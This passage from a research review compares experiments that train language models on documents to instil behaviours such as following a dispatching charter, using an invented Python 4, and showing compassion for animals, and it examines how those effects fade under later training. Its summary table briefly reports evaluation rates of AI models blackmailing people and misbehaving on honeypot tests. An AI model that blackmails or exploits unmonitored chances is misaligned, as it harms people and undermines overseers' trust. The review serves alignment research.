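Baines and colleagues also tested whether documents can teach conduct that developers can't demonstrate, as developers hope. Seven of the charter's rules can decide which crew gets a run. The documents covered all seven, but the task examples in this experiment depended on only five. The other two were the limit of three runs a week and the preference for crews with more deferrals. This time every task example followed the charter, so nothing in the later training contradicted the documents.

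All the models learned the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly, whether or not they had been trained on the documents. On the two rules the task examples never used, training on 190 million tokens of documents raised the largest model's score from 19% to 53%, and the 27-billion-parameter model's from 26% to 37%. This shows transfer beyond the task examples, but the largest model still got nearly half of these decisions wrong.

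Even this gain came partly from documents that demonstrated the two missing rules. About half of all the documents worked through a specific case, for instance by listing four crews' deferrals and naming the winner. The gain shrank without such cases, but it is unclear by how much. Baines and colleagues say that it fell "by a factor of" 0.73 in the largest model and 0.35 in the other, which could mean either the share lost or the share kept.

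In the 12-billion-parameter model, 50 million tokens of documents with worked cases for every rule raised charter-following from 22% to 65%. The same number of tokens with only general descriptions raised it to 37%. Nearly two-thirds of the larger gain therefore depended on the documents' content rather than their length.

In a 26-billion-parameter model, the documents had a weaker effect after RL than after imitation, though how much weaker is uncertain. Baines and colleagues report a 34% gain after imitation in their main account, but their full results show that the model followed the charter 40% of the time and the control 20%, a gain of 20 percentage points. Either gain is well above the one after RL without written reasoning. The control was also trained on fewer tokens at the document stage, 50 million against 190 million, so the charter was not the only difference between the two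 models.

### A programming language that fades

The loss was slower in a second setting. Baines and colleagues invented a version of the programming language Python, called Python 4, in which every line ends with two semicolons and there is a third truth value, "Perhaps", in addition to true and false. They wrote 50 million tokens of documents about it and trained the largest model on these documents four times, for a total of 200 million tokens. Later training consisted mainly of correct Python 4 programs that used four of the language's unusual rules. Four other rules appeared in the documents but never in these programs.

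Before this later training, the largest model used the four missing rules in 75% of the tests designed for them. This fell to 68% after 256 examples and 50% after 1,024. In a 12-billion-parameter model that had been trained on 22 million tokens, it fell from 48% to 25% and then to 9%. The examples left out the four rules without contradicting them, and the models may have learned that Python 4 programs look like the ones in the examples.

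Here, more document training did seem to make the change last longer. After the largest model was trained on 40 million tokens, its use of the missing rules later fell from 41% to 11%, so it kept about a quarter of what it had learned. After 200 million tokens, it kept about two-thirds. The larger total came from repeating the same documents, so repetition alone may reduce forgetting. The dispatching results suggest that repetition is less effective against training examples that contradict what the model learned, but the two tasks differ too much to be sure.

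RL had a different effect in this setting. A 31-billion-parameter model that reasoned before answering used almost none of the demonstrated or missing rules at first. During training, its use of the missing rules rose and levelled off at around 20%, while its use of the demonstrated rules passed 70%.

All these experiments are limited because both settings are fictional, the general assistant training was much shorter than a commercial developer's, and nearly every model was trained only once. Baines and colleagues also expect that leading companies have more effective methods. The experiments show that document training can be fragile under conditions a developer might well meet, but not how often it is fragile in released models.

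### Compassion for animals after unrelated training

In the dispatching task, the later examples directly concerned the trained behaviour, whereas in *Alignment midtraining for animals* the later training was unrelated to the trained behaviour, compassion for animals. The paper chose this subject because ordinary safety training includes little about it, which makes the effect of new data easier to see.

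The researchers trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model already trained as an assistant, on one of two collections. One contained about 3,000 documents, such as policy memos, research abstracts and news articles, in which attention to animal welfare leads to better results. The other contained a similar number of chats in which a user asks about an animal and the assistant answers compassionately.

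The researchers tested both models on 26 questions about situations such as spraying a large cornfield or collecting a newly discovered sea creature. A language model judged each answer on whichever of 13 criteria applied, including whether it offered ways to reduce harm and whether it admitted uncertainty. They then trained both models on ordinary chats unrelated to animals and tested them again.

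| Unrelated chats added | Trained on documents | Trained on chats | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% | 36.4 points |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% | 6.2 points |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% | 0.5 points |

The documents had a large advantage at first. Most of it disappeared after 2,500 unrelated chats, although the remaining 6 points were still statistically significant. After 5,000, the difference was no longer significant.

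The two drops in the document-trained model's advantage happened in different ways. Over the first 2,500 chats, the model lost 29 points, which looks like true wash-out. Over the next 2,500, it gained 4 points, but the gap closed because the chat-trained model gained 10. A model that loses its advantage therefore hasn't necessarily lost a trained value. The researchers suspect that the chat-trained model improved because the later chats had a different structure from its animal chats.

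It is also unclear how much of either model's compassion at the end came from its animal training. In a separate experiment, a model trained on documents about urban density scored 44.8% on the same questions, compared with 55.7% for one trained on animal documents. A score of about 52% may therefore be only modestly higher than the model would have scored without any text about animals.

The study summarises these results inconsistently. It says in its abstract that the advantage disappears after 5,000 samples, but it lists among its contributions improvements that "survive subsequent conventional fine-tuning" and concludes that documents are more robust than chats. The figures support the abstract, since a small advantage remained after 2,500 unrelated chats and none remained after 5,000.

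### Equal examples, unequal tokens

The initial gap of 36 points could be due to the amount of training text, so it doesn't show that documents teach values better than chats do. The two collections had about the same number of examples, but the documents were much longer, and the chat-trained model learned only from the assistant's replies, which averaged 74 tokens. The document-trained model therefore learned from 5.12 million tokens and the chat-trained model from 0.19 million, a ratio of 27 to 1. Elsewhere the study gives the sizes as 3 million and 188,000 tokens, which is still 16 to 1. It acknowledges that it compares two whole training methods and so leaves the effect of format alone unknown.

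The documents were also less varied than the chats. On a standard measure of similarity in meaning, pairs of documents scored 0.476 and pairs of chats 0.207. The researchers deliberately repeated phrases such as "welfare considerations" across documents of different subjects and types, hoping the repetition would create a strong association. The documents also reused more of their word pairs, though longer collections tend to do that anyway. Because the documents had both more tokens and more repetition, the experiment doesn't show which of the two helped.

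Scores varied with the model that wrote the documents, even when the template stayed the same. Documents by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite led to a score of 46.7%, compared with 38.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37.3% for Grok-4-Fast. The study suggests that some models write better training data. But Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also judged the answers, and it may have favoured its own style, which a model trained on its documents would have picked up. A second judge from another company would help to settle this.

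Models trained on the animal documents also scored higher on questions about compassion for people than models trained on documents about urban density, although the animal documents never mentioned humans. The difference was still significant after later chat training (p = 0.009). This is the best support for the study's claim that the effect survives further training, but it comes from a different test with only 15 questions, and the researchers did not correct for the many comparisons they made.

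In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, further training washed out the gain in compassion, whereas the models trained by Tice and colleagues kept most of their improvement through 1.9 million further conversations. *Alignment midtraining for animals* suggests that the order of training explains the difference, since it added documents to a finished assistant while Tice and colleagues started from a base model. But one of its own experiments also started from a base model, and ordinary chat training greatly reduced compassion there too, although RL that rewarded general helpfulness did not. The amount of text may also explain the difference, because Tice and colleagues used about a thousand times as many tokens. They also tested with multiple-choice questions similar to their documents, and a learned response may be easier to keep on such questions.

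### The main experiments side by side

The table lists the main experiments in which researchers tried to improve a model's behaviour. Its middle columns give each study's closest test and a more distant one. A dash means there is no separate result to compare.

| Experiment | Amount | Close test | More distant test | After later training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solaiman and Dennison, questions and answers | 80 texts | Ratings rose on all eight subjects | Mostly more neutral words in phrase completions | — |
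| Han and colleagues, anti-stereotype sentences about race | 500 sentences | GPT-2's stereotype score on one benchmark went from 58.9% to 47.4% (ideal 50%) | — | — |
| Tice and colleagues, documents about good AIs | About 5.5 billion tokens, 1% of training data | Misaligned choices on article questions fell from 45% to 9% | On textbook questions, from 40% to 6% | Textbook questions after post-training: 10%, against 29% without the documents |
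| OpenAI, part of the same collection | 230,000 documents, 340 million tokens | Better answers to the multiple-choice questions | No consistent effect of the message in chats or tasks with tools | All results come after reasoning training |
| Kutasov and colleagues, constitution documents and stories | Over 300 million tokens in one mixture | Better recall of the constitution | Blackmail fell from 65% to 19% in one version | Advantage lasted through RL for harmless conduct |
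| Kutasov and colleagues, advice on dilemmas | 3 million tokens | — | Honeypot misbehaviour fell from 22% to about 1% | — |
| Baines and colleagues, charter documents | 190 million tokens | Charter followed 90% of the time, against 37% for the control | Rules absent from the task examples: 53%, against 19% | 13% with 164 conflicting task examples |
| *Alignment midtraining for animals* | About 3,000 documents | 76.8%, against 40.4% for chats | More compassion for people than a control | 52.2%, against 51.7% for chats |
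| Jagadeesh and colleagues, rewards for good conduct | 5% of an RL mixture | Average score rose from 0.41 to 0.61 | Better on 44 of 53 outside tests | Less damage from harmful fine-tuning than a model without RL |

Plotting improvement against the amount of data across these rows would produce a meaningless curve. Three million tokens of advice would appear to work better than 300 million tokens of documents, and 340 million tokens at OpenAI would appear to do less than 80 short answers did for GPT-3.

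The amounts are in different units. Sentences, documents and tokens can be roughly converted into one another, but a share of an RL mixture can't, because the model generates its own replies and may produce many for each request. The amounts also don't reflect data quality, which mattered a great deal for both the advice set and the charter documents.

The tests also differ in their starting rates of misbehaviour and in how closely they resemble the training data, even within one column. The comparison models differ too. Some had no extra training, some were trained on unrelated text, and the one in the animal study had learned the same value from chats.

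The last column is the least comparable, because "lasting" means something different in each row. Later training did not address the subject in the animal study, rewarded harmless conduct at Anthropic, and contradicted the documents in the dispatching task. To find out whether an improvement will survive, a developer needs to test it with the later training the model will actually receive, including any small share of examples that happen to reward the old behaviour.

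Some single studies give curves, but the shapes differ. The effect of charter documents levelled off in the largest dispatching model by 190 million tokens, while the blackmail rate in Anthropic's study was still falling as the document mixture approached 350 million. To draw a curve that applies more widely, researchers would have to keep the model, the tests and the later training fixed and change only one of the four quantities at a time. For example, they could compare training on 1,000 documents ten times with training on 10,000 once, then repeat both with documents from a single template. Baines and colleagues come closest, varying the number of document tokens and the share of conflicting examples separately, but they cover only one invented job.
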